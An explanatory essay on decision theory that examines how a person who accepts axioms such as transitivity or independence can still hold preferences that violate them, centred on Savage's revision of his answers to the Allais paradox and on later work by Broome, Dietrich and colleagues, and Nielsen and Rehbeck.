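# When an Agent's Preferences Violate a Decision Theory It Accepts

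## What does it mean to accept a decision theory and still violate it?

Decision theory is the study of the reasoning behind choices. Its normative branch concerns what an agent's preferences ought to be like, where an agent is anything that can deliberate and act (usually a person). Its core is a short list of rules, called axioms, about how preferences should fit together. Many people who study the axioms come to think them correct, and some of them then discover that their own preferences break one. Leonard Savage, the American statistician who built one of the standard versions of the theory, discovered this about his own preferences in 1952, when the French economist Maurice Allais put some hypothetical choices to him. It is hard to say whether someone in that position has to change a preference, and if so, which one.

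The axioms restrict which preferences an agent can hold together, but not which particular things it prefers. In *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Lara Buchak compares them with the rules of logic, which determine whether beliefs about the rain are consistent with one another, but not whether it is raining. Similarly, an agent may rank tea above coffee or coffee above tea, as long as its rankings as a whole are coherent. A violation is therefore a set of preferences that the agent's standard does not allow it to hold together. The standard is the theory, or the single axiom, that the agent accepts as an account of how its preferences ought to be.

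### Preferences and the axioms

The basic relation is weak preference, and the others follow from it.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A ≿ B | weak preference | the agent ranks A at least as high as B |
| A ≻ B | strict preference | A ≿ B, and not B ≿ A |
| A ~ B | indifference | A ≿ B and B ≿ A |
| neither A ≿ B nor B ≿ A | incompleteness | the agent has no ranking of A and B |

Someone weakly prefers A to B if they prefer A or are indifferent between the two, just as x ≥ y allows x and y to be equal. "Weakly" doesn't describe the strength of the preference, so someone who would give up a year's salary to get A instead of B also weakly prefers A to B.

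Incompleteness is easy to mistake for indifference, but a small bonus can help distinguish them. Savage (1972) observed in *The Foundations of Statistics* that if a person is indifferent between two options, an arbitrarily small bonus attached to one of them should tip the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* gives the example of a person who cannot say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. Adding ten dollars to one side would hardly help her, because she has not ranked the two options, even as equal. Some such gaps close once the person reflects or learns more, and others may never close.

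Theorists also disagree about what a preference is. Some economists identify it with choice, or a disposition to choose. On that view completeness holds automatically, because a person facing two options will end up with one of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that one option is more desirable than another, which explains choices and is distinct from them. The judgement view makes better sense of the problem here, because it allows an agent to hold conflicting preferences, and notice the conflict, before choosing anything.

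Expected utility theory, the orthodox normative theory, rests on four axioms. Completeness rules out gaps: for any A and B, either A ≿ B or B ≿ A. Transitivity makes rankings chain together: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C. The remaining two concern lotteries, meaning options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. Write pA + (1 − p)C for the lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. Independence is the axiom that, for any p greater than 0 and no greater than 1,

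A ≿ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C.

Under independence, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged. For example, if tails sends you to Amsterdam whatever you choose, the coin should not affect which holiday you prefer on heads. Savage's version, in which the agent supplies its own probabilities, uses a similar condition called the sure-thing principle. Continuity requires that if A ≻ B ≻ C, the agent is indifferent between B and some lottery over A and C.

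Together the four axioms entail that the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility, at least where each lottery has finitely many possible outcomes. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives the formal statement. There is a function u, which assigns a number to every outcome o, such that for all lotteries X and Y

X ≿ Y if and only if Σ p<sub>X</sub>(o)·u(o) ≥ Σ p<sub>Y</sub>(o)·u(o),

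where p<sub>X</sub>(o) is the probability of o in X. Each sum is an expected utility: multiply the utility of every outcome by its probability and add up the results. The formula also makes it plain why independence holds. When two lotteries share a component, the same amount appears on both sides and cancels.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1, the lottery's expected utility is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4, so u(Bangkok) = 3/4 as well. A fair coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam has an expected utility of 1/2, so she conforms to the theory only if she prefers Bangkok to the coin toss. (The scale is arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at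 5, Bangkok is at 4 and the coin toss at 3.) If she prefers the coin toss, she violates the theory. Nothing is wrong with that preference alone, but it is inconsistent with her indifference between Bangkok and the first lottery.

The calculation derived the traveller's utilities from her preferences. If those preferences break the axioms, no utility function u fits all of them. She can't fix the violation by consulting her utility function, because she would have to decide which preferences to trust before she had one.

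### A description or a standard

The axioms can be used to describe how people choose or to judge how they choose. If someone's preferences are intransitive, transitivity has failed as a prediction and the theorist has to explain why, but it may still be a sound norm, with the chooser at fault for violating it. Savage drew this distinction between what he called the empirical and the normative interpretations. He thought the theory was a crude but sometimes handy guide to how people behave, and he mainly used it "to police my own decisions for consistency".

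Buchak adds an interpretive use of the theory, which is to work out what a person believes and wants by assuming that her preferences mostly fit it. A woman who gets up at seven most mornings to run, but occasionally sleeps through the alarm, still prefers to exercise in the morning. We count the missed run as a lapse because she usually runs. Similarly, an agent can occasionally violate the axioms and still be intelligible.

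The descriptive and normative readings may be harder to separate than Savage wanted. In *Savage Revisited* (1986), the statistician Glenn Shafer argued that Savage's case for the normative reading relies heavily on assumptions that empirical research has refuted. If he is right, evidence about how people choose has some bearing on whether to accept the theory, but someone who accepts it and chooses against it would still be violating it.

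### Three things that "accepting" can mean

Accepting an axiom can mean believing that rationality requires it, intending to follow it, or being disposed to correct departures from it when one finds them. These often occur together, but an agent can have one without another. A student can be convinced by a lecture that rational preferences are transitive and never resolve to make her own transitive. A purchasing manager with no opinion about rationality can re-rank his suppliers whenever he notices that his preferences among them form a cycle.

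Savage imagined a critic who has none of the three. The critic seldom makes mistakes in logic, disregards Savage's postulates because they offend his taste, and sees no reason to follow a theory somebody else made up. Savage admitted that he did not see how to refute this critic. But the puzzle about revision does not arise for the critic, because he is not in conflict with himself.

A person can believe that transitivity is a requirement and still have intransitive preferences, because the belief is about a pattern and people tend to form preferences one pair at a time. Twenty options make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, any of which might contain a loop, and hardly anyone would check them all. Savage made a similar point about mathematics when he observed that a person who believed the axioms and everything that follows from them could state the ten-thousandth digit of π on demand. Richard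 Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, holds that the standard theory is essentially correct for agents who have thought through all the implications of their judgements, which people rarely have. People may not even have existing preferences to check. Brian Kim, in *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, starts from psychological research suggesting that people often construct their preferences as they face each decision. If so, a person can form three preferences on three occasions, each sensible at the time, without ever considering them together.

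Intentions fail differently, when people don't carry them out. Erik Olsson's *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi* (2006) explains the philosopher Isaac Levi's distinction between taking on a commitment, which is something like making a promise, and living up to it. The causes Levi listed for falling short include a lack of calculating capacity, an emotional storm, and distraction from self-critical reflection. In Olsson's example, a person who believes that Nancy is south of Hamburg learns from a map that Helsinki is north of Hamburg. She has thereby committed herself to believing that Nancy is south of Helsinki, though this may not occur to her until later.

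Levi worked this out mainly for belief, but he took attitudes in general to be commitments, so it extends naturally to preference. Someone who intends her preferences to be transitive and who ranks A over B and B over C has committed herself to ranking A over C, whether or not she has noticed. Such commitments may be harder to fulfil for preference than for belief. People usually form the belief about Helsinki once the geography is pointed out, but a person can see that she ought to rank A over C and still find C more attractive. Olsson holds, however, that talk of commitment is empty unless taking on a commitment makes one at least somewhat more likely to fulfil it. If the axiom had no influence at all on an agent's preferences, we would have reason to doubt that the agent had accepted it.

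A disposition to correct departures from a theory cannot guarantee that there are none, because it operates only after a departure has occurred and the agent has noticed it. Savage reported that when someone points out that he has preferred f to g, g to h and h to f, he feels uncomfortable, much as he does on learning that some of his beliefs contradict each other, and that he finds it "not at all difficult to reverse" one of the preferences. He offered this only as a report of his own introspection, and it concerns loops he already knew about. Before he noticed those loops, he had them and the disposition to correct them at the same time.

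### Three contracts

In the simplest violation of this kind, an agent accepts transitivity but has the preferences A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A. Gustafsson gives an example set in 1955. A dean has three contracts for a candidate: A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B because A carries more prestige for only slightly less money, and she prefers B to C for the same reason. But she prefers C to A because the difference in pay is large enough to outweigh the difference in prestige. She has a decent reason for each preference, so her problem is harder than a lapse of attention would be.

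The preferences A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A violate transitivity. The first two imply A ≿ B and B ≿ C, so transitivity requires A ≿ C. But C ≻ A means that C ≿ A and *not* A ≿ C.

There is a milder variant. Suppose that, when the candidate compares A and C, the extra thousand dollars and the two steps of rank exactly balance, so that she has A ≻ B, B ≻ C and A ~ C. Her strict preferences no longer run in a circle. They break transitivity of weak preference even so:

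1. A ~ C includes C ≿ A.
2. A ≻ B includes A ≿ B.
3. From C ≿ A and A ≿ B, transitivity gives C ≿ B.
4. But B ≻ C means that C ≿ B is false.

Some arguments do not apply to the variant. Gustafsson begins his defence of the axioms with a weaker requirement, that if X ≻ Y and Y ≻ Z then it is not the case that Z ≻ X. The candidate with the full cycle violates this requirement, but the candidate with the milder preferences satisfies it, so an argument against strict cycles must be extended before it applies to her.

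If she has never compared A with C, her preferences still violate transitivity, read strictly, because A ≿ C is missing. But she can fix this by adding A ≻ C, without giving up any preference she has. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists follow the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in asking only that an agent with incomplete preferences be able to complete them without violating requirements such as transitivity. She meets that condition. In the cycle and the milder variant, every pair is already ranked, so the candidate has to change an existing preference to satisfy transitivity.

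We should also check that each letter stands for the same option throughout. Buchak retells a case from the philosopher John Broome in which Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him; staying at home to Rome, because Rome bores him; and mountaineering to staying at home, because he doesn't want to be a coward. These preferences form a cycle if staying at home is the same option in both comparisons. But for Maurice, staying at home after turning down the mountains may be a different option from staying at home after turning down Rome. That makes four options, and his preferences among them need not be cyclic. Options should be distinguished this way sparingly, because if every change of alternatives produced a new option, nobody could violate transitivity, and accepting it would not constrain anyone's preferences. We can assume that Contract C is the same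 to the candidate whichever contract she refuses for it, so her cycle is real.

### What the candidate has to settle

Arguments about agents like her rely on two ideas about sequences of choices. A money pump is a series of choices in which an agent, following its preferences, pays for something it could have kept for free. The candidate might pay the dean a little for each of three swaps and end up with the contract she started with. An agent is dynamically consistent if, when it reaches a later choice, it still prefers the option it preferred in advance. Someone who prefers at noon to skip wine at dinner, but at eight prefers to drink it, is dynamically inconsistent.

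Suppose the candidate has seen that her preferences form a cycle. Whether accepting transitivity obliges her to revise anything is a separate question from what she should revise. Reversing any one of her three preferences would make the set transitive, so she can't use the axiom to pick one, and she might also ask whether transitivity should be her standard. She could be obliged to revise something without being obliged to revise any particular preference. She also needs a way to choose until she has made up her mind. The dean may want her to sign a contract this afternoon, and whichever one she signs, she will prefer another that is available.

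## How did Savage correct a preference that broke his own theory?

Savage had two preferences that his theory did not allow him to hold together, and both appealed to him. He was in much the same position as the candidate with the three contracts, although his violation did not involve a cycle. He later published an account of how he came to change one of the preferences.

The Centre National de la Recherche Scientifique, France's state research organisation, held a conference on the theory of risk in Paris from 12 to 17 May 1952. Savage presented his axioms there as principles that "nobody would like deliberately to contravene". Mongin (2019), who quotes the remark in *The Allais Paradox*, reports that a mostly American group defended expected utility theory at the meeting and a few Frenchmen attacked it, Allais most persistently. Savage and Allais already knew each other's views. Savage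 had written to Allais in December 1951, apparently to ask for comments on his manuscript (Heukelom 2014, *A history of the Allais paradox*). During a lunch break at the conference, Allais asked Savage to make two hypothetical choices, and Savage's answers were inconsistent with his own theory (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden 2020, *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*).

The conference proceedings do not mention this conversation, and it is uncertain whether Allais put one problem to Savage or several. But Savage's book, first published in 1954, describes his reaction to one pair of choices that he credited to Allais.

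Allais wanted to know whether a rational man *should* behave as the theory requires, not whether people actually do. As Mongin points out, almost everyone at the conference conceded that people fall short of the theory. Allais thought a prudent, reasonable person could make the choices he had in mind. If so, rationality could not require the axioms.

### The four gambles

Savage gave the choices in dollars. "Nothing" here means that the person stays as they are.

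| | Option | Prizes |
|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | Gamble 1 | $500,000 for certain |
| | Gamble 2 | 10% chance of $2,500,000, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| Situation 2 | Gamble 3 | 11% chance of $500,000, 89% chance of nothing |
| | Gamble 4 | 10% chance of $2,500,000, 90% chance of nothing |

Allais's prizes were 100 million and 500 million francs, or roughly $285,000 and $1.4 million at the exchange rate Savage used. Savage chose larger, round figures in the same one-to-five ratio. In 2020 money, Savage's prizes would be about ten times as large, so the certain prize in Gamble 1 would be something like $5 million.

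Savage immediately preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He expected many readers to share these preferences, and he could explain them. In Situation 1, the chance of a very large fortune does not seem worth even a small risk of losing a large one. In Situation 2, the chances of winning are nearly equal, so the bigger prize looks better.

No assignment of utilities fits both preferences. Let *z*, *m* and *b* be the utilities of nothing, $500,000 and $2,500,000. If the person prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, then

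*m* > 0.10*b* + 0.89*m* + 0.01*z*,

and subtracting 0.89*m* from both sides gives

0.11*m* > 0.10*b* + 0.01*z*.

If the person prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, then

0.10*b* + 0.90*z* > 0.11*m* + 0.89*z*,

and subtracting 0.89*z* from both sides gives

0.10*b* + 0.01*z* > 0.11*m*.

The two results contradict each other. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so we can set *z* to 0. Preferring Gamble 1 then requires the larger prize to have less than 1.1 times the utility of the smaller one, and preferring Gamble 4 requires it to have more. A cautious person might well put the ratio below 1.1, but then they should also prefer Gamble 3 to Gamble 4.

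The same conflict appears if we apply independence. Let L be a lottery with a 10/11 chance of $2,500,000 and a 1/11 chance of nothing. Gamble 1 gives an 11% chance of $500,000 and Gamble 2 gives an 11% chance of L, and both yield $500,000 in the other 89% of cases. Gambles 3 and 4 also give an 11% chance of $500,000 and L respectively, but yield nothing in the other 89%. Under independence, the shared 89% makes no difference, so both situations reduce to a choice between $500,000 and L.

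The pattern doesn't depend on money. At the conference, the French engineer Georges Morlat described a choice between a 1% chance of the guillotine and a 2% chance with a much larger prize for survivors. Many people he had asked took the safer option. When the chances were 49% and 50% instead, they took the larger prize, since they were in grave danger either way. These preferences violate expected utility theory in the same way as Savage's, and Morlat did not think them unreasonable.

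### The sure-thing principle and P2

The algebra shows that Savage had broken at least one of his axioms, but not which one. His axioms concern acts. An act assigns a consequence to each state of the world, and an event is a set of states. Allais had stated the gambles as percentages, so Savage had to restate them in these terms to find the axiom he had broken.

The axiom was P2, which he had introduced with the example of a businessman considering buying a property. The businessman believes that the coming presidential election affects how attractive the purchase is. He asks himself whether he would buy if he knew that the Republican would win, and decides that he would. He decides the same for the Democrat. He therefore decides to buy, although he doesn't know who will win. Savage called the principle behind this decision the sure-thing principle. Apart from the assumption that preferences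 form a complete and transitive ranking, he knew of no principle of decision outside logic that people accept so readily.

P2 is the formal counterpart. Take four acts f, g, f′ and g′ and an event B, and suppose that

1. outside B, f has the same consequences as g, and f′ has the same consequences as g′;
2. within B, f has the same consequences as f′, and g has the same consequences as g′;
3. f ≿ g.

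Then P2 requires that f′ ≿ g′. In other words, if two acts have the same consequences outside B, replacing those shared consequences with different shared consequences should not change the preference between the acts.

The sure-thing principle supports P2. Since f and g agree outside B, a person who knew that B had not occurred would have no reason to prefer one to the other, so any preference between them must come from what happens within B. The same is true of f′ and g′, and within B, f′ is identical to f and g′ is identical to g.

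The sure-thing principle differs from P2. It refers to what a person would prefer if he *knew* that an event had occurred, and Savage's formal theory has no term for knowledge. He could define "preferring f to g given B" as preferring f to g after both acts are altered to agree outside B. That definition works only if the preference doesn't depend on how the acts are made to agree, which P2 guarantees. But if Savage used P2 to define the principle's terms, using the principle to argue for P2 would be circular. He therefore treated the sure-thing principle as a loose, informal idea that an ordinary reader would find obvious, and P2 as a precise postulate that it suggests.

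### The lottery with a hundred tickets

Savage thought that anyone who has "tentatively accepted a normative theory" should look hard at the cases where it seems to give the wrong answer, and reflect on whether to trust their first impression or the theory in each one. He expected deduction to be of little help with this. He thought that someone who still has both preferences after thorough deliberation must abandon or modify the sure-thing principle, just as the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli gave up the rule of maximising expected money when it conflicted with sensible choices. Mongin compares this procedure to reflective equilibrium in moral philosophy, in which a person adjusts principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together.

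To reflect on Allais's gambles, Savage imagined a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets, each equally likely to win.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

These gambles have the same prizes and chances as the ones Allais described. If B is the event that one of tickets 1 to 11 comes up, the table also fits the conditions of P2. In the last column, Gamble 1 agrees with Gamble 2, and Gamble 3 with Gamble 4. In the other columns, Gamble 1 agrees with Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 with Gamble 4. To satisfy P2, anyone who prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 must also prefer Gamble 3 to Gamble 4.

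Savage reasoned that if one of tickets 12 to 100 came up, his choice would make no difference in either situation, so he considered only tickets 1 to 11, where the two situations are exactly alike. In both, he had to decide whether to exchange a gift of $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of winning $2,500,000. He consulted his "purely personal taste" and found that he would rather have the gift. He therefore kept his preference for Gamble 1 over Gamble 2 but reversed his other preference, now favoring Gamble 3 over Gamble 4.

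Savage claimed "universality, or objectivity" only for the conclusion that both situations depend on the same question. The answer was a matter of taste. Someone who would rather have the chance of $2,500,000 could follow the same steps and end up preferring Gambles 2 and 4, which also satisfies P2.

Allais would have objected to setting tickets 12 to 100 aside. When the economist Paul Samuelson defended independence with a similar argument at the conference, Allais replied that reasoning from what happens after the draw ignores how the parts of a lottery combine beforehand. In Gamble 1, tickets 12 to 100 carry the same prize as tickets 1 to 11, so the person is certain of a fortune. In Gamble 3, tickets 1 to 11 carry the same prize as in Gamble 1 but give her only an 11% chance of winning it. A person who values certainty for its own sake will think Savage removed the feature she cares about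 when he covered the last column.

Ole Hagen raised a different objection in 1972, which Mongin endorses. Savage's table is only one way of turning the percentages into tickets. We could move the $2,500,000 prize in Gamble 4 from tickets 2–11 to tickets 91–100. Gamble 4 would still give a 10% chance of $2,500,000, but the two situations would no longer match after we cross out the tickets on which the options agree. P2 would therefore not connect the two choices, and Savage could not have reached his conclusion from that table.

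Savage can answer Hagen's objection with two further assumptions. The first is that only the probabilities of the prizes matter, so the person should be indifferent between the two versions of Gamble 4. The second is transitivity, so if she prefers Gamble 3 to one version, she should prefer it to the other. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) suggests that the dispute between Allais and Savage could focus on these two assumptions instead of on independence. Both follow from Savage's theory, so the objection should not trouble someone who accepts all of it. But Savage was supposed to be testing the theory against a difficult case, and the table he used relies on more of the theory than P2.

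### In what sense was it an error?

Savage wrote that in reversing his preference between Gambles 3 and 4 he seemed to have corrected an error. He admitted that there is "an important sense in which preferences, being entirely subjective, cannot be in error", but he thought that in a subtler sense they can be.

Savage explained the subtler sense only with an example. A car costs $2,134.56, or $2,228.41 with a radio, and the man buying it is inclined to pay for the radio because the difference seems small to him. Then he asks himself whether he would spend $93.85 on a radio for a car he already owned. He is sure that he wouldn't, and concludes that he has made an error.

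Dietrich and colleagues explain how the example resembles the gambles. An extra $93.85 feels small on top of two thousand dollars and large on its own. Similarly, the difference between a 90% and an 89% chance of getting nothing feels negligible, while the difference between a 1% chance and no chance feels serious. In Situation 2, Allais's percentages prompt people to compare 90% with 89%, while the ticket table prompts them to compare 1% with zero.

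But Savage did not say why the comparison with zero is the correct one. The man might equally conclude that he is too stingy about small purchases, and that seeing the radio as part of a large one gives him a better sense of what $93.85 is worth to him. Economists often make a similar point about gambles for small stakes, where people seem to be far more cautious than they have reason to be. So the example makes it plausible that a preference can be an error by the person's own lights, but it does not provide a test for finding the error. (Which of two conflicting preferences ought to go is a question for later.)

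Savage also reported that, although he had changed his mind about the gambles, he still felt "an intuitive attraction" to his original preferences when the gambles were presented as Allais had presented them.

### Broome's doubt

In his 2013 book *Rationality Through Reasoning*, John Broome doubted that accepting an axiom is enough to bring a person's preferences into line with it. If he is right, Savage's change of mind needs further explanation. Broome complained that many writers on rationality describe what it requires and stop there, as if anyone who knew a requirement could reason their way to meeting it. In *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*, Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2019) turned his account into a formal model and used it to work out how far reasoning can go toward meeting such requirements.

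In the model, a mental state consists of a content and a type of attitude towards it, such as belief, intention or preference. For example, believing that it is raining and preferring swimming to eating are both mental states. A person's *constitution*, C, is the set of all the mental states she has at a given time. A requirement is a condition on C, and she violates it if C does not meet it.

This model treats strict preference and indifference as separate attitudes. A person can therefore prefer x to y and also prefer y to x, which is impossible if we define strict preference in terms of weak preference, as above. This makes the model useful for describing someone who is halfway through changing her mind.

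Reasoning changes a constitution C through rules. A rule consists of a set of premise states P and a conclusion state c. If C contains everything in P, applying the rule adds c to C, giving C ∪ {c}. For example, someone who intends to swim and believes that swimming requires undressing can reason her way to an intention to undress. She thinks about swimming and undressing, and needn't think about her own intentions. She also needn't be able to state the rule. Drawing the conclusion from the premises only has to seem right to her.

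Suppose the candidate with the three contracts believes that rationality requires transitive preferences. This belief is about her preferences and does not give her a rule for reasoning with them. She may even believe she would be better off with such a rule, but a step of reasoning does not start to seem right to a person just because it would be useful if it did.

She might reason less directly, from "rationality requires me to have this preference" to an intention to have it. Broome saw two difficulties with this. The axioms rarely require any particular preference, and in her case they only forbid a combination of preferences. Even if she chose a preference to adopt, intending to have it would not usually produce it.

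Broome considered an exception. If a preference is merely a state that would typically lead a person to choose one option over another, then some preferences are intentions, and she may be able to reason her way to those directly. He found this notion of preference artificial. A person can also change her preferences indirectly, by hiring a hypnotist or following a programme of self-persuasion, but then the hypnotist or the programme causes the change, not her reasoning.

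### Which requirements can reasoning reach?

Dietrich and colleagues sort requirements by their form, and the form largely determines whether reasoning can bring a person to satisfy them.

| Kind | What it demands | Example | Can reasoning achieve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closedness | if you have certain attitudes, have a certain further one | if you prefer x to y and y to z, prefer x to z | yes |
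| Consistency | do not have all of certain attitudes together | do not prefer both x to y and y to x | no |
| Completeness | have at least one of certain attitudes | prefer x to y, prefer y to x, or be indifferent | only at the risk of inconsistency |

Closedness requirements suit reasoning because each one corresponds to a rule that takes the attitudes in the requirement's "if" clause as premises and adds the one in its "then" clause. A person who used all of these rules would satisfy every closedness requirement of her theory. If she was consistent to begin with, the rules would never make her inconsistent.

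No set of rules achieves any consistency requirement. Suppose a requirement forbids having all the attitudes in a set F, and a person has all of them. Every rule either adds an attitude or does nothing, so however long she reasons, she will still have everything in F and violate the requirement.

The candidate is such a person. She prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. She can reason "rather A than B, and rather B than C, so rather A than C", which adds the preference that transitivity requires. But she still prefers C to A. If she keeps reasoning this way, she will combine that preference with her preference for A over B and come to prefer C to B. She will also combine it with her preference for B over C and come to prefer B to A. Each step follows a sensible rule, but she ends up worse off than when she started, because she now prefers each contract to each of the others.

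Completeness requirements raise a different problem. A person with no ranking of x and y could adopt the rule "always come to prefer x to y", which requires no premises. The rule would fill the gap, but it is arbitrary, and if she already prefers y to z and z to x, the new preference creates a cycle. Dietrich and colleagues prove that if each way of filling a gap would conflict with some consistent set of attitudes, any set of rules that always fills it will make some consistent people inconsistent. They suggest that completeness may not be a requirement of rationality when nothing else a person believes or prefers favours one ranking over another.

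The negative results depend on Broome's view that reasoning cannot start from or end in the absence of an attitude. In some formal theories of belief revision, a person can drop a belief when it conflicts with new information. If that counts as reasoning, reasoning can also achieve consistency. Broome replies that someone who concludes she ought to give up a belief has so far only acquired another belief.

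### Savage's change of mind in four stages

Savage had to lose a preference as well as gain one, so on this account reasoning alone could not have made the correction. Dietrich and colleagues reconstruct what happened by combining Broome's account with psychology's familiar distinction between automatic mental processes, which quickly produce impressions and feelings, and slow, conscious reasoning.

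1. **First reaction.** Allais's percentages prompt Savage to prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He does not reason his way to these preferences. They are immediate responses to the way Allais presents the gambles.
2. **Reaction to the tickets.** Savage looks at the ticket table and finds that, assuming one of tickets 1 to 11 comes up, he prefers Gamble 3 to Gamble 4. Assuming one of the other tickets comes up, he is indifferent, because both gambles then pay nothing. He also believes that one of tickets 1 to 11 might come up. These attitudes are largely automatic too.
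3. **Reasoning.** Savage combines the attitudes from the second stage. Assuming a low ticket, rather Gamble 3 than Gamble 4; assuming a high ticket, just as well one as the other; maybe a low ticket; so, rather Gamble 3 than Gamble 4. This adds a new preference to his constitution.
4. **Disappearance.** Savage now prefers Gamble 3 to Gamble 4 and also Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. The older preference fades.

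The rule in the third stage corresponds to the sure-thing principle and helps Savage meet a closedness requirement. But once he has applied it, his two preferences between Gambles 3 and 4 violate a consistency requirement, and no further reasoning can remove either preference.

Savage's remarks about cyclic preferences suggest how the fourth stage might have felt. When he considered three such preferences together, he found that at least one of them was not a preference at all, "at any rate not any more". He describes noticing this rather than concluding it. Dietrich and colleagues assume the same thing happened with the gambles.

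Reasoning can still help an attitude to fade. In their earlier paper, Dietrich and colleagues describe three ways this might happen. A person may reason her way out of her grounds for an attitude, which then lapses. The attitude may need refreshing from time to time, and a new, conflicting attitude may prevent this. Or an attitude she formed consciously may crowd out one she formed without thinking. In each case an automatic process removes the old attitude, and reasoning only supplies the new one.

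Savage's reasoning started from a preference for the gift of $500,000 over the 10-to-1 chance. That preference was as much a gut reaction as the one he gave up, so the reasoning doesn't explain why he adopted the new preference. Dietrich and colleagues think the explanation is his attitude to the two presentations. He approved of the ticket table, which sets out acts, states and consequences just as his theory does, and so he identified with the preference he formed while looking at it. By choosing to concentrate on the table, he controlled what he was automatically reacting to, much as someone on a tight budget might stay out of expensive shops.

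This would also explain why the old attraction persisted. When Savage thought about the percentages again, he had the same reaction but no longer endorsed it. Someone without his fondness for the table could follow him through the first three stages and then lose the new preference instead of the old one, or find that the old one returned as soon as she went back to the percentages. Experiments would have to show how other people respond to Savage's argument. The four stages are reconstructed from about a page of one man's recollections, so they show one way such a correction could work, which may not be the usual way.

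The reconstruction also makes it hard to find an ordinary mistake behind Savage's first answer. He knew all the prizes and their chances. He made no error in reasoning, because he had not reasoned about the choice, and nothing suggests that he chose against his better judgement. At most he overlooked a way of comparing the gambles. Dietrich and colleagues therefore deny that his case supports economists who treat violations of the axioms as mistakes that hide a person's true preferences, and who design policies to correct them. Those economists need a source of error that almost everyone would recognise as an error, and Savage's account does not contain one.

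Savage called his preference for Gamble 4 over Gamble 3 an error, rather than the violation of P2. Similarly, the car buyer's error was his inclination to pay $93.85 for the radio, rather than the inconsistency between that inclination and his other preferences. Savage could not have identified the mistaken preference from P2 alone, because reversing his preference between Gambles 1 and 2 would also have satisfied P2.

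Savage wrote that his way of looking at the gambles "amounts to repeated use of the sure-thing principle", which could mean either that he used the principle (P2) as a premise, treating it as a requirement, or that he simply reasoned in accordance with it. Dietrich and colleagues favour the second reading because every step he reported is about tickets, prizes and which gamble he would rather have. On this reading, accepting the theory gave him a reason to re-examine the gambles and a table for comparing them, but he did not infer his new preference from the belief that rationality required it.

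## What do people do when shown that their choices break a rule they accept?

When Savage compared his two answers to Allais, he wanted to change one of them. The economist Itzhak Gilboa, in *Questions in Decision Theory*, uses this kind of wish to define rationality. On his definition, which comes from earlier work with David Schmeidler, a way of behaving is rational for a person if she does not wish to change it once someone has analysed it for her, and irrational if she does. The analysis may only point out features of what she has already chosen, such as that it breaks transitivity. It may not include new facts about the options, because anyone might change a choice after learning something new.

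Gilboa's test makes rationality relative to the person. Savage's first preferences were irrational for him, but the same preferences were presumably rational for Allais, who knew the arguments against them and stood by them. The test also makes rationality partly an empirical question. A theorist can prove that a pattern of choices violates independence, but has to show people their own violations to find out whether they want to correct them. Experimenters have been doing this since the 1960s, with conflicting results.

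### Asking people which rules they want

In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon gave people decisions that tend to produce violations, discussed the violations with them and let them change their answers. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people hypothetical gambles like Allais's, showed them arguments for and against their choices, and found that few revised them. Neither experiment first established whether the people accepted the rule. Someone who still has Allais's preferences after hearing Savage's argument may, unlike Savage, never have accepted the sure-thing principle. Embarrassment alone may lead someone to change her answer when an expert explains her violation to her.

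In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tried to avoid both problems. Before seeing any lotteries, their 110 subjects, mostly Ohio State undergraduates, said which rules they wanted their choices to follow. The experimenters explained each rule with coloured circles that could stand for any lottery with prizes between $0 and $30. If a subject selected transitivity and later chose A over B and B over C, she would automatically be assigned A over C. If she didn't select it, she would choose between A and C herself. Any of these decisions could determine her payment. Since people generally dislike having choices made for them, Nielsen and Rehbeck regard this as a demanding test of whether someone wants a rule.

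Selecting a rule in this way is closest to intending to follow it, and is a less reliable sign of what a person believes about rationality. She might think transitivity is a requirement of rationality and still prefer to make her own choices, confident they will be transitive anyway.

Besides transitivity and independence, subjects considered four other rules:

- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** if you choose p from p, q and r, choose p when only p and q are on offer.
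- **Dominance** (in full, first-order stochastic dominance): choose the lottery that gives you a better chance of reaching some amounts and no worse a chance of reaching any other.
- **Branch independence:** if two lotteries share a component, replacing it in both with a different shared component should not reverse your choice.
- **Consistency:** if you choose p over q once, choose p over q every time.

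Branch independence is the nearest of these to Savage's P2.

People might select rules out of laziness, confusion or deference to the experimenter. To test for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck mixed in an opposite for each rule, called a control axiom. Under the opposite of transitivity, if you choose A over B and B over C, you should choose C over A. Subjects selected the real rules about 85% of the time and the opposites about 11% of the time. Sixty per cent of subjects selected all six real rules.

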